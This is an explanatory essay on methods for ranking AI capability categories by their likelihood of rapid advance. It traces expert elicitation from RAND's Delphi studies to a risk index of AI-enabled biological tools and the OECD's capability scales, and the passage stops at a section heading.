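# Scoring and ranking AI capability categories by their likelihood of rapid advance

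## What a ranking of AI capability categories is, and where the method comes from

A ranking of AI capability categories lists kinds of things AI systems can do, starting with those most likely to improve quickly over a stated period. Each category is a named group of abilities, such as protein engineering or computer use, that the people making the list treat as one unit. They usually ask experts to score every category on what speeds up or slows its progress (funding, policy attention, efforts to scale up, technical barriers), and then combine the scores.

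A ranking of AI capability categories is a guess about where to look for rapid progress, with the reasons written down so that other people can argue with them. People make these rankings because nobody can examine every category closely. Suppose a government institute that tests AI systems has a dozen candidate areas but only enough staff to study three properly this year. It has to choose before it knows where the progress will be. It could waste most of its effort on an area that doesn't advance and find out late about rapid progress in an area it skipped.

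### Fastest, soonest and most dangerous

Most AI forecasting is about when something will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviews the main methods: expert surveys, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and trend extrapolation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and RAND's staff directed and checked it.) The headline results are dates, such as those from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer put a 50% chance on machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the answer a year before. In the same survey, the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

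An institute with three places to fill can't use either date to judge whether protein design will improve more next year than automated chemistry. Even a separate date for each category wouldn't show this, because a category can reach its milestone first just by having started close to it.

Ranking AI capabilities is arguably easier than predicting when they will arrive. If experts are too optimistic about all of AI by roughly the same amount, their dates will be wrong, but their order may still be right because the shared error cancels. This only works if the error is shared. Experts caught up in excitement about one field will rank it too high.

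How dangerous a capability is differs from how fast it is likely to advance. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. These tools are specialised models, trained on biological data, that predict or design molecules, sequences or experiments. A tool rated Red could barely change for years while a harmless one improves every month. An evaluator will probably want to know about both danger and speed, but it's better to rank them separately, since a reader of a combined list can't tell whether a category is near the top because it is advancing quickly or because it is dangerous.

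### The steps

The work runs in six steps, and each one hands its product to the next.

1. **Choose categories.** A broad field of AI goes in, and a short list of capability categories comes out.
2. **Choose criteria.** Ideas about what speeds or slows progress go in, and a list of criteria comes out, each being one factor on which every category will get a score.
3. **Elicit scores.** The experts' knowledge goes in, and a grid of criterion scores comes out, with one number for each category on each criterion.
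4. **Combine.** The grid and a rule for weighting the criteria go in, and a single category score for each category comes out.
5. **Rank.** The category scores go in, and an ordered list comes out.
6. **Check against events.** The list and a record of what later happened go in, and a judgement of how well the order held up comes out.

The last step requires a definition of "rapid advance" that is set before scoring begins. A rapid advance is a gain in a category's capability that is large for the period the forecast covers. Each study must specify how large the gain has to be and how it is measured, because otherwise almost any outcome can count as a success.

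The usual criteria also include scale-up interventions and technical barriers. A scale-up intervention is a deliberate effort to enlarge something a category depends on, such as running a programme to generate data or building an automated laboratory. A technical barrier is a missing input or unsolved problem that holds a category back in the short run, regardless of spending.

The ranking method draws on four older methods. A horizon scan is a systematic search for developments that aren't yet prominent but may soon matter, and it can supply candidates for the first step. Expert elicitation is any structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts. Delphi is expert elicitation in rounds. The experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers. A composite index is a number calculated from several indicators by a stated rule for scaling,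 weighting and combining them. For example, the United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

### Delphi at RAND

Delphi is the oldest of these methods with a direct link to AI forecasting. Dayé (2018) traces it to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts could predict. *Delphi technique* (McKiernan, 2007) explains that RAND's analysts kept facing military problems with no scientific laws on which to base a model, so they looked for the most reliable way to use expert opinion instead. One in-house project combined the published forecasts of horse-racing handicappers, which anyone could check within a day. In another study, experts estimated how many bombs would be needed, and a chart reproduced by Sustainability Methods, an online guide to research methods, shows their estimates converging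 over successive rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published the bomb study in 1963, in what Khodyakov (2023) identifies as the first journal article on Delphi.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three basic features. The organisers keep opinions anonymous, give the group a summary of each round before the next, and express the group's final view as a statistic. Anonymity is meant to stop people deferring to whoever is most senior or persuasive. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, adds that the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend or change it.

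Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made clear how much they hoped to do with the method. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of the four questionnaires, which went out roughly two months apart. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

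The science panel first named inventions it thought both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the answers to 49 items and asked each expert to assign each item probabilities across a series of time periods. From these they calculated the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened, then listed the items in order of the median year across experts. They produced the automation panel's list the same way. Automatic language translation with correct grammar ranked tenth of 25, automated interpretation of medical symptoms fourteenth, and a machine that could score above 150 on standard IQ tests eighteenth. This list already ranked AI capabilities, but by how soon they were expected rather than how fast they would advance.

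The automation panel also used a method closer to the modern one. Its members proposed ten remedies for unemployment caused by automation and rated each on effectiveness, desirability and probability of adoption. The three sets of averages were highly correlated, perhaps because good policies tend to be adopted, or perhaps because each respondent's overall opinion of a remedy determined all three ratings. The same doubt applies to any ranking built from several criteria, because four scores that always move together carry little more information than one.

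Agreement among Delphi panelists doesn't make their forecast accurate. Dalkey found that opinions usually converge strongly from round to round, but a group can converge on a mistake, and showing dissenters where the majority stands may add to that risk. Gordon and Helmer conceded that the narrowing of answers might partly reflect sharper wording of the questions, and that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover the unexpected. A ranking has a similar limit, because no later step can restore a category that the first step leaves out. Some of their panels' forecasts also missed badly. Bauman points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panels expected a world population of 8 billion by 2100, when it was already 7.8 billion as she wrote.

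The harshest criticism came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the method by professional standards for social experiments and test design, and concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He would have kept it, at most, as an informal aid to thinking. His criticism doesn't seem to justify giving up on structured elicitation because, as Gordon and Helmer argued in their own defence, unstructured opinion has most of the same defects and makes them harder to see. But Sackman's objection about validation is a good one, and careful procedure alone doesn't resolve it.

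### From national surveys to AI

Governments took up the method anyway. Japan has run large Delphi surveys of science and technology about every five years since 1971, and Germany and Britain ran their own in the 1990s. Many of the target dates in these national surveys have now passed. The surveys also asked about more than dates. The Japanese ones, for example, asked how important each development was and what stood in its way, and such questions are recognisable early versions of the criteria in today's rankings.

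Horizon scanning developed in parallel, in fields that needed to notice new developments early. Health services scan for new drugs and devices to plan evaluations and budgets before the products arrive. In conservation, the zoologist William Sutherland and colleagues have published a yearly scan since 2009. Participants nominate little-known issues, score them privately, discuss them and score them again to produce a list of fifteen. This type of scan therefore includes a Delphi-like scoring stage.

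Horizon scans of AI came later. From 2016 to 2019, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge ran a scanning project that mapped possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences, partly to decide which research should come first. Its organisers sought the areas of greatest disagreement and brought in AI sceptics, almost the opposite of steering a panel towards consensus. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has since issued an "AIxBio Horizon Scan", on AI and biology together, for the winter of 2025–2026. Delphi has also been used to study the future of AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024, covering health care, manufacturing and general capabilities.

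*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used the Delphi method to develop a research agenda for AI forecasting. The organisers asked 32 experts which questions and methods researchers should prioritise, and fifteen replied. The organisers merged the answers into lists and opened them to anonymous discussion, which drew two minor comments. Twelve of the fifteen then scored the items from 1 to 5 on importance and on feasibility, but many skipped items, so a typical average is based on eight or nine people's scores.

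The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, at 4.62, followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision makers, at 4.54. "Why is progress faster in some metrics than others?", which is close to the question behind any ranking of categories, scored only 3.40 for importance, below the average of 3.83, although the experts thought it somewhat more feasible than most. Delphi, a method of polling experts, scored 3.69 for importance, barely above the average for methods, while hybrids of statistics and judgement scored 4.52.

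Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported importance and feasibility side by side and never merged them. Taking a plain average of the two would change the order of the questions without changing any expert's scores. Validation would stay high at 4.23. The question of how to aggregate and report metrics, well down the list on importance at 4.09, would climb almost level with it at 4.20 because the experts found it so feasible. Informing decision makers would fall from second place to behind several other questions, at 3.94.

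### A rank is not a probability

An ordinal ranking gives places: first, second, third. A probability gives the chance, from 0 to 1, that a defined event will happen. Someone who has probabilities for every category can always derive a ranking from them, as long as they refer to the same sort of event over the same period. Nobody can go the other way. Here are three sets of invented chances that categories A, B and C will advance rapidly:

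| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 60% | 58% | 5% |
| Second case | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| Third case | 3% | 2% | 1% |

All three cases produce the same ranking but call for different decisions. An institute that can study only one category loses almost nothing by picking B over A in the first case, but loses a lot in the second. In the third, it should probably spend the year on something else. Ranks also can't be multiplied by the size of a possible harm, so a ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether a mild danger in first place deserves more attention than a severe one in fourth.

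A category score of 4.2 out of 5 does not mean an 84% chance of a rapid advance, even though the decimal place makes it look more informative than a rank. To convert scores into chances, someone would need a record of how often past categories with scores around 4.2 advanced rapidly. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts to calibrate against among the field's main weaknesses.

Small gaps between scores may not reflect real differences. In the 2020 study, the top two questions were 0.08 apart. Eight people scored the first question, and the standard error of its average was about 0.26, more than three times the gap. A slightly different group could easily have reversed the order of the two questions.

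In the 1964 study, two items swapped order. The science panel's first probabilities gave a median date of 1993 for chemical control over heredity and 2050 for personality-control drugs. After two more rounds, with some rewording and some changes in who answered, the medians were 2000 for heredity and 1983 for the drugs. The middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to 2010 for heredity and from 1980 to 2000 for the drugs, so the two ranges overlapped by a decade. The published list ranks the drugs tenth and heredity nineteenth, and those ranks alone don't show the overlap.

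Rankings and probability forecasts also differ in how they can be checked. If experts give five categories a 60% chance each and none of them advances, the result counts against the forecast but not against a ranking of the same five, which gives only their order. Anyone who wants to know how likely an advance is therefore has to define what counts as one, then ask for probabilities when collecting the experts' judgments.

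## A worked case: eight categories of AI-enabled biological tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools is a good case because it assesses both how dangerous today's tools are and how much each kind of tool might change, which are easy to confuse. Webster and colleagues published it in September 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British organisation that works with the UK government on extreme biological risks.

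In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) says the project aimed to describe state-of-the-art tools and to develop a way of assessing their risks that others could repeat. The results are meant to help evaluators decide which tools to test in depth.

Most of the figures people quote from the index are about danger. The work on how categories might change is closer to a ranking by likelihood of rapid advance, but the public summaries don't rank the eight categories.

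### The eight categories

Zakaria lists the categories with these numbers, which are labels and not ranks:

1. Viral vector design. A viral vector is a modified virus that carries genetic material into cells, as in gene therapy.
2. Protein engineering, which means designing or altering proteins to do a particular job.
3. Small biomolecule design, which includes the search for new drugs.
4. Genetic modification and genome design.
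5. Pathogen property prediction, which means predicting how a disease-causing organism will behave.
6. Immune system modelling and vaccine design.
7. Host–pathogen interaction prediction, which covers how such an organism and the body it infects affect each other.
8. Experimental design, simulation and automation.

Seven of the eight categories cover biological subjects, while the eighth, automation, is a way of working. Better automation could speed up progress in the other seven, because researchers usually have to make and test a biological design to find out whether it works. Experts scoring automation would therefore need to know whether to count only progress in automation or also the progress it causes in the other categories.

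Progress can also come from outside all eight categories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude designed new proteins that bind to chosen targets, and that experiments confirmed the designs. This is a gain in protein engineering, but a list of specialised protein tools would miss it. Zakaria raises a similar concern about the whole classification, noting that the boundaries between specialised biological tools and general AI are blurring and that rigid categories fail to capture edge cases.

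### From 1,131 tools to 57

The researchers found 1,131 tools: 890 through a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 through a targeted search. They shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, meaning capabilities near the best available. They then assessed 57 of these in detail, about one in twenty of the tools found. They selected this "minimal set" to cover different tasks within each category, different types of tool and different capabilities that someone could misuse.

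Experts' suggestions made up 17% of the total, so a search of published papers alone could have missed a lot. It's harder to say how much the whole search missed, but one way to estimate this is from the overlap between two independent searches. If one search finds 100 tools and another finds 50, of which 40 were already on the first list, the first search seems to catch about 80% of what exists, which implies roughly 125 tools in all. Zakaria's three figures add up exactly to her total, so each tool appears under only one heading and the figures don't show the overlap.

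Chan and colleagues put the number of tools at 1,107, which is 24 (about 2%) fewer than Zakaria's 1,131. They evidently describe the same search, with the same 76 countries and the same 57 tools assessed in detail. Neither source explains the gap, though a late correction or a different way of removing duplicates could easily produce it. The 24 tools might also have had no identifiable country, but this fits badly with Zakaria's map of the 76 countries, which she labels as covering all 1,131 tools.

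The gap doesn't affect the danger ratings, which are based on the 57. It's also tiny compared with the differences between surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, cites another study that covered only 375 biological AI tools. The number of tools reported in a category therefore depends heavily on the survey.

### Two assessments

After the shortlisting, the method splits into an assessment of the landscape and an assessment of individual tools.

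| | Landscape assessment | Tool assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whole categories | Single tools |
| Contents | Time of release, geographical location, risk-chain mapping, potential for change | Misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability |
| Use | Seeing where the field is heading | Deciding which tools need attention now |
| Public result | Rapid growth in all eight categories, with no order among them | 13 tools Red, 15 Amber, 29 neither |

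"Potential for change" is the part that matters most for forecasting. Zakaria names it but doesn't give its criteria, its scale, the scores or who assigned them. Funding, policy attention, scale-up interventions and technical barriers would be natural criteria, but her presentation doesn't confirm that Webster and colleagues used them. Even if they did, those criteria might not predict progress.

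The phrase is also too vague to test without a definition. A category could have a lot of potential for change because its methods are improving quickly, or because it has barely started and has most of its development ahead of it. A young field with no money has plenty of room to improve but little chance of doing so by next year, so two experts could reasonably score it at opposite ends of the scale.

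Suppose instead that the scorers agreed to define a rapid advance in protein engineering as a doubling, within two years, of the share of designs that work when a laboratory makes them. Experts who gave different scores would then at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

### Reading the Red and Amber ratings

The assessment gave each tool a composite score. According to CLTR's announcement of the index, which appears in Tessa and Anemone (2025), *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, a newsletter about catastrophic biological risks, the score combines capabilities, accessibility and technological maturity. The public summaries omit the rule for combining them, so readers can't tell from them whether a tool that is very capable but hard to obtain can still score highly.

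Zakaria reports that 23% of the tools fell under "Recommended action", 26% fell under "Consider action", and 51% needed no immediate action. For 57 tools, those percentages match the 13 Red and 15 Amber tools that RAND reports, with the other 29 needing no immediate action. Amber tools warrant a case-by-case follow-up assessment.

The 57 tools weren't a random sample of the 1,131. The researchers drew them from the tools that looked strongest and deliberately included a variety of misuse-relevant capabilities, so the share of Red tools is probably higher among the 57 than across the full list. The 23% therefore shouldn't be applied to the full list to conclude that about 260 tools are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the 57 "the highest-performing tools", which is slightly imprecise because the researchers also selected for variety.

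Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools (8 of 13) were fully open-source, and that 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open-source component. These percentages don't show that dangerous tools are less open than the rest, because the first counts only fully open tools and the second counts tools with any open component. Accessibility was also part of the rating, so it isn't surprising that many Red tools are easy to get.

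Their more useful finding is that misuse-relevant capability and accessibility were uncorrelated across the tools. Developers therefore don't seem to have been restricting access to their tools according to how easily someone could misuse them.

Could the Red ratings still roughly indicate which categories will advance fastest? In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short paper from a three-day hackathon, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) say that protein engineering has the most items requiring immediate action of any category in the index. A reader might conclude that protein engineering ranks first.

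But the count depends on how many tools from each category reached the final 57, which was about seven on average. A category with 4 Red tools out of 12 would have a higher count than one with 3 out of 4, even though the second has a much higher proportion. With numbers this small, a different rating for one or two tools could change the order.

Including maturity in the index could even reverse the order. A mature tool is presumably more worrying than a prototype because it works reliably, but a mature category may have less room to improve.

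Rating tools one at a time also leaves out what happens when people combine them. Zakaria argues that the risk changes fundamentally once someone connects a biological tool to general-purpose AI that can plan, or embeds it in a system that automates repeated attempts. Chan and colleagues add that risk depends on who is using a tool, including their expertise, intent and access to laboratories. A single composite score for a tool can't show how much it would help a beginner compared with an expert.

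### Counting tools

The growing number of tools is the closest thing to public evidence about the speed of advance. Zakaria says all eight categories are growing rapidly. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* charts the overall rise, crediting Webster and colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, developers released almost as many tools in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined.

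That comparison makes the growth sound faster than it is. Suppose releases grow by the same factor, x, every year. Releases over two years equal those over the previous four when x⁴ = 1 + x², which gives x ≈ 1.27. Steady growth of at most 27% a year would therefore produce the reported pattern, and at that rate the yearly number of new tools doubles about every three years. This is fast, but it describes all the categories together, and a ranking depends on the differences between them.

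A category can also gain many tools without its best tool improving. Zakaria points out that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power and open datasets, so a large number of similar tools may mostly show that a field is easy to enter.

A single release can matter more than dozens of others, but a count of tools gives them all equal weight. Chan and colleagues describe one system whose designed proteins bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as proteins from earlier design methods. That range makes it hard to put one number on the advance, since a threefold gain and a 300-fold gain would lead to very different judgements about how fast the field is moving.

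Zakaria also cites, as a sign of acceleration, that most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers build new tools to beat old ones, so a list of the best tools will usually consist mostly of recent ones even if the field is moving at a constant pace. To show acceleration, someone would need to compile the same kind of list for an earlier date and find that its tools were older, on average, at that date.

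### Dated predictions without scores

NTI's AIxBio horizon scans give written predictions with dates rather than scores. The winter 2025–2026 scan drew on 21 experts, and a second scan followed in spring 2026.

A dated prediction is useful because readers can check it. Suppose a report predicts that by June 2027 an automated laboratory will design, make and test a new protein without human help. In July 2027, readers can find out whether this happened. They may disagree about what counts as human help, but they will be disagreeing about a real event. They can't check a score of 4.1 for laboratory automation in this way unless the scorers also said what a high score should lead to.

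Prose forecasts can be just as hard to test, though. NTI expects the 18 months after the winter scan, which end in about the middle of 2027, to be pivotal. "Pivotal" is so vague that it's hard to think of anything that could happen by then to clearly prove the claim wrong.

Readers can check the reasoning more easily from scores than from prose predictions. If the publishers release all the scores and weights, a reader who thinks the experts overrated funding can reduce its weight and see whether the order changes. The reader can also see that the experts considered every category. If prose predictions don't mention vaccine design, the reader can't tell whether the experts expected little progress there or nobody in the group knew the field.

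Webster and colleagues didn't publish the names of the 57 tools scored in the Global Risk Index. Manlangit and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate choice, to avoid giving people who might misuse the tools a list to start from. That seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't score the same tools again and see whether they agree.

Manlangit and colleagues ran into this problem when they set out to study how the United States and Britain govern protein engineering tools. They had to build a substitute list from databases kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. They started with 361 protein engineering models and assigned 103 of them to a country by hand, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. They admit that the result differs from the list behind the index. It omits some influential protein models because Epoch AI had classed them as "general purpose",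 and at least one other well-known tool because it wasn't in the data. The specialised database included later versions of one family of models, but the general database contained only the original.

A ranking of categories could avoid most of this conflict between secrecy and checking. For example, publishing a score of 4 out of 5 for funding in protein engineering would reveal very little that could help someone cause harm. The publishers could keep the names of tools private and still release the criteria, the weights and every category's scores. They could also attach a dated prediction to each category so that readers could check both the reasoning and the outcome.

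### The Risk Index Observatory

A one-time index goes out of date. The first recommendation in Zakaria's presentation is to repeat the assessment periodically and monitor trends, and RAND is developing the Risk Index Observatory (RIO) to do this continuously. The project list on RAND's *terrorism risk management* page lists RIO with the date 1 June 2026.

RAND plans to automate much of the work. Automated web searches would eventually detect new tools in near-real time. A specialised language model would then help with a first screening based on the tools' technical descriptions, so that experts could concentrate on those that most need review. The assessments would cover capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. A public website would provide general summaries and charts, but only trusted government audiences would have access to the more detailed assessments.

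RAND is also planning a calculator for developers. Developers would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, and get an estimate of its risk with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator won't function as a safety certificate.

Repeated assessments could provide a record of change, which a single index can't. If RAND assessed the best tools in each category every six months using the same method, readers could see which categories had advanced most and compare this with what experts had expected. The plans are mainly about finding and rating tools. Zakaria says that RIO will analyse trends across the landscape, but neither she nor RAND describes a forecast of which categories will advance fastest. Anyone making such a forecast would still need this kind of record to test it.

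The record is only useful if the method stays the same, and automation makes that harder. As the web search improves, it will find more tools, so a category may seem to grow when only the search has changed. A newer language model could also screen the same tools differently. RAND could keep a fixed set of old tools and reassess them after every update. If their ratings change without new information about the tools, the method has changed and RAND would need to adjust for it.

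RAND should also keep a dated copy of every set of ratings. A dashboard showing the latest ratings is convenient for a government official deciding what to do this week, but if each update overwrites the last, nobody will be able to check whether earlier warnings were right.

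## Choosing the categories and defining rapid advance

The biological index divides its field by application, such as designing proteins. Researchers also divide AI by human ability, such as language or vision, or by task and milestone, as surveys of AI researchers usually do.

Categories based on applications suit people who fund or regulate AI, since budgets and laws tend to be organized by application. Milestones are the easiest categories to check. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's panel forecast automatic translation with correct grammar, and people could later check whether it existed. But a field can improve for ten years without reaching its milestone, and a forecast that tracks only the milestone would miss that progress.

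The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) chose human abilities as its categories. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), it argues that tasks make poor categories because a modern economy contains thousands of them, and most draw on several skills that AI may affect differently. Basic abilities are far fewer and hardly change over time, so the same categories should still make sense after years of progress in AI.

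### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD spent five years building its scales with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The scales cover nine abilities, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but the OECD left it out of the first release.

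The experts rated the best systems of November 2024. Those ratings are too old to describe AI today, but they show how the method works. Many levels have no formal test, so the experts used their own judgement for those. According to the OECD's overview, a system earns a level by reliably showing most of the abilities described for it. Under the stricter standard in the methods chapter, the system must be able to do everything up to that level. In practice the experts seem to have followed the looser rule. They put language models at level 3 for language because the models met most of the other requirements, even though they invented facts and couldn't learn as they went along.

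Each rating describes the best system of any kind. Creativity got a 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while language models were typically at level 2. On social interaction, the language model GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got a 2. GPT-4o had a good social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body but could solve only very basic problems.

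All nine ratings came out at 2 or 3. The OECD says this follows indirectly from how the experts built the scales, putting what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what remained at the top. A 3 for vision and a 2 for problem solving therefore don't show that vision is the more advanced field. For example, overcoming hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, is at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but critical evaluation of knowledge is at level 3 on the metacognition scale, which covers how well a system monitors its own thinking. The OECD admits that it may have to harmonise the scales.

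### Four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) used the scales to describe four possible futures. In one, progress stalls and every rating stays where it was. The table gives the other three.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
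| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Hobbs and colleagues call these scores hypothetical and give the scenarios no probabilities. The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another, so the table can't be evidence for how the abilities rank, even though problem solving and metacognition make the largest gain, or share it, in all three columns. Hobbs and colleagues also sketch eight variants in which some abilities break from the trend, including one where robots improve even though progress in general slows.

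Whole levels are too coarse to separate nine categories, since seven of them gain exactly one level if progress continues. The top of the scale also distorts the last column, where social interaction gains three levels and language gains two. Both reach the maximum of 5, and the gains differ only because language started higher.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, who came closer to giving a ranking. They expected fast progress in well-defined reasoning such as mathematics and programming, in software agents, in specialist knowledge, and in combining text, images and sensor data. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, metacognition, open-ended social tasks and general problem solving, though they thought fast progress was plausible there too.

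This fits badly with the table, where problem solving and metacognition have some of the largest gains. The category boundaries are probably part of the reason. The OECD's "problem solving" category includes both mathematics, which the experts expected to advance quickly, and unfamiliar real-world problems, which they didn't. If the OECD split the category, the halves could be at opposite ends of a ranking.

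### How boundaries change the order

A broad category is more likely than a narrow one to contain a breakthrough because it covers more research areas. Suppose each small area has an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough next year. A category that covers five areas then has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of containing at least one, and a category that covers ten has about a 65% chance. If experts rank categories by this chance, the broadest comes first even though its areas are no more promising than the others. The effect shrinks if areas tend to have breakthroughs together. If all ten areas would have a breakthrough or none would, the chance stays at 10%.

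A stricter definition of success reverses the effect, making broader categories less likely to qualify. The OECD assesses social interaction along seven dimensions and metacognition along three. Suppose each dimension has an independent 80% chance of reaching the next level, and a category moves up only if all its dimensions do. Metacognition then has a 51% chance of moving up (0.8³), and social interaction has a 21% chance (0.8⁷). Organisers therefore have to decide whether a rapid advance can occur in any part of a category or must occur across all of it. They can also reduce the effect of breadth by choosing categories of similar breadth.

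When categories overlap, one advance can raise the scores of several. On the OECD's list, robotic intelligence draws on the full range of human abilities, and physical manipulation includes the eyesight needed to handle objects. Better computer vision could therefore raise the scores for vision, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, and a reader might mistake one advance for three.

The "Forgetful AI" variant in Hobbs and colleagues depends on links between categories. In it, AI improves quickly in most respects, but its memory lags. Compared with the main scenario, the score for knowledge, learning and memory drops from 4 to 3. Social interaction also drops from 3 to 2 and problem solving from 4 to 3, because both rely on memory. An institute that picked these three categories to spread its risk would still be relying largely on progress in memory.

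A ranking can't include a category that nobody had thought of when the organisers drew up the list. Hobbs and colleagues trace "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering, to OpenAI's release of its o1 series in 2024. A list of model types written in 2022 would probably have had no category for them. A list of human abilities is less prone to this problem, since reasoning models fit under problem solving, but even the OECD expects that later versions may need to cover things AI can do and people can't. Organisers can add a line for "anything else" and record what the experts write there.

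### What should count as an advance?

A rise of one level on an OECD scale is a poor measure of progress over a year or two, though it's easy to explain. The levels differ in kind, and the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. A category can improve a lot without reaching the next level, or reach it after a small improvement. In 2024 the experts found that a few vision systems had some level 4 abilities, but not reliably enough to count. A modest gain in reliability might have moved vision up a level, while language, which had only just reached level 3, was much further from the next one.

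Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, give finer measurements, but each has a lowest and highest possible score. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, in 2024 and 20% in 2025. On an invented reading test, the best score might rise from 95% to 99% over the same period. If a rapid advance is defined as, for example, "at least 10 points in a year", mathematics qualifies with a gain of 18 points, but reading doesn't with a gain of 4.

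The order changes if the organisers rank the categories by the proportional drop in failures. The mathematics systems went from failing 98% of the problems to failing 80%, so their failures fell by less than a fifth, while the reading systems' failures fell by four fifths. Reading could not have met the 10-point definition, because it had only five points left to gain.

A category's scores can also rise from near zero to near the maximum during a single forecast. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that it had reached 97.6% on a corrected set of problems by September 2026, and Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. Anyone who kept using that tier would then see almost no further advance, even if AI kept getting better at mathematics.

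Task length has no fixed upper limit. Researchers measure a task by how long it takes a human, estimate the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, and then count how often that length doubles. Going from 2 minutes to 4 counts the same as going from 2 hours to 4. Hobbs and colleagues give these lengths for seven kinds of work, including software engineering, web navigation and controlling a simulated robot arm.

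But the measure needs longer tasks as models improve. METR, a research organisation that measures task lengths, said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measure also needs tasks with a clear length and definition of success, so it's hard to see how it could apply to creativity or most social interaction.

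Counting new tools is easier for many categories, but the biological index showed that a category can gain dozens of tools without its best tool improving.

### Technology readiness levels

A technology readiness level measures how far a technology has progressed from idea to working product. NASA's scale has nine levels. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes level 1 as the point where researchers have observed the basic principles and level 9 as when the actual system has been proven in its operating environment.

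Martínez‐Plumed, Gómez and Hernández‐Orallo (2021) applied the scale to AI in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels*. They reasoned that research breakthroughs and good benchmark results don't directly turn into usable technology. They added a second dimension, generality, meaning the breadth of what a technology has to do, and charted many AI technologies on both. Narrow versions could reach high readiness levels that more general versions still could not. They then used the timelines of several technologies, at different degrees of generality, to help forecast short- and medium-term trends.

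Generality matters for a ranking because a category may not have a single readiness level. A robot that carries boxes around one kind of warehouse could be at level 9 while a robot that can tidy any house is at level 3. If the organisers ask experts to score "robotics", one expert may think of the warehouse robot and another of the household robot. *RAIL* (2026), a proposal to merge three AI readiness scales into one, takes from this work the principle that a readiness level means little unless it specifies how general the technology has to be.

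One of the three scales in *RAIL* also sets a technology's overall readiness at its lowest score on several dimensions, including the maturity of its algorithms and the quality and legality of its data. A category that scores 6 for algorithms and 3 for data would stay at 3 overall even if its algorithms improved to 9. That's sensible for a buyer, who can't use even a very capable system without lawful data, but it would hide a rapid advance in what the algorithms can do.

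A rise in readiness level is a weak measure of capability, because a company can move a system from level 7 to level 9 by testing and installing it, without making it any better at its job. A discovery may also transform a field yet leave it at level 3 for years. Forecasting readiness is better for someone who wants to know when a technology will be in use, such as a hospital planning its purchases. An institute that tests what new AI systems can do should probably choose another measure.

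### Fast, close or surprising

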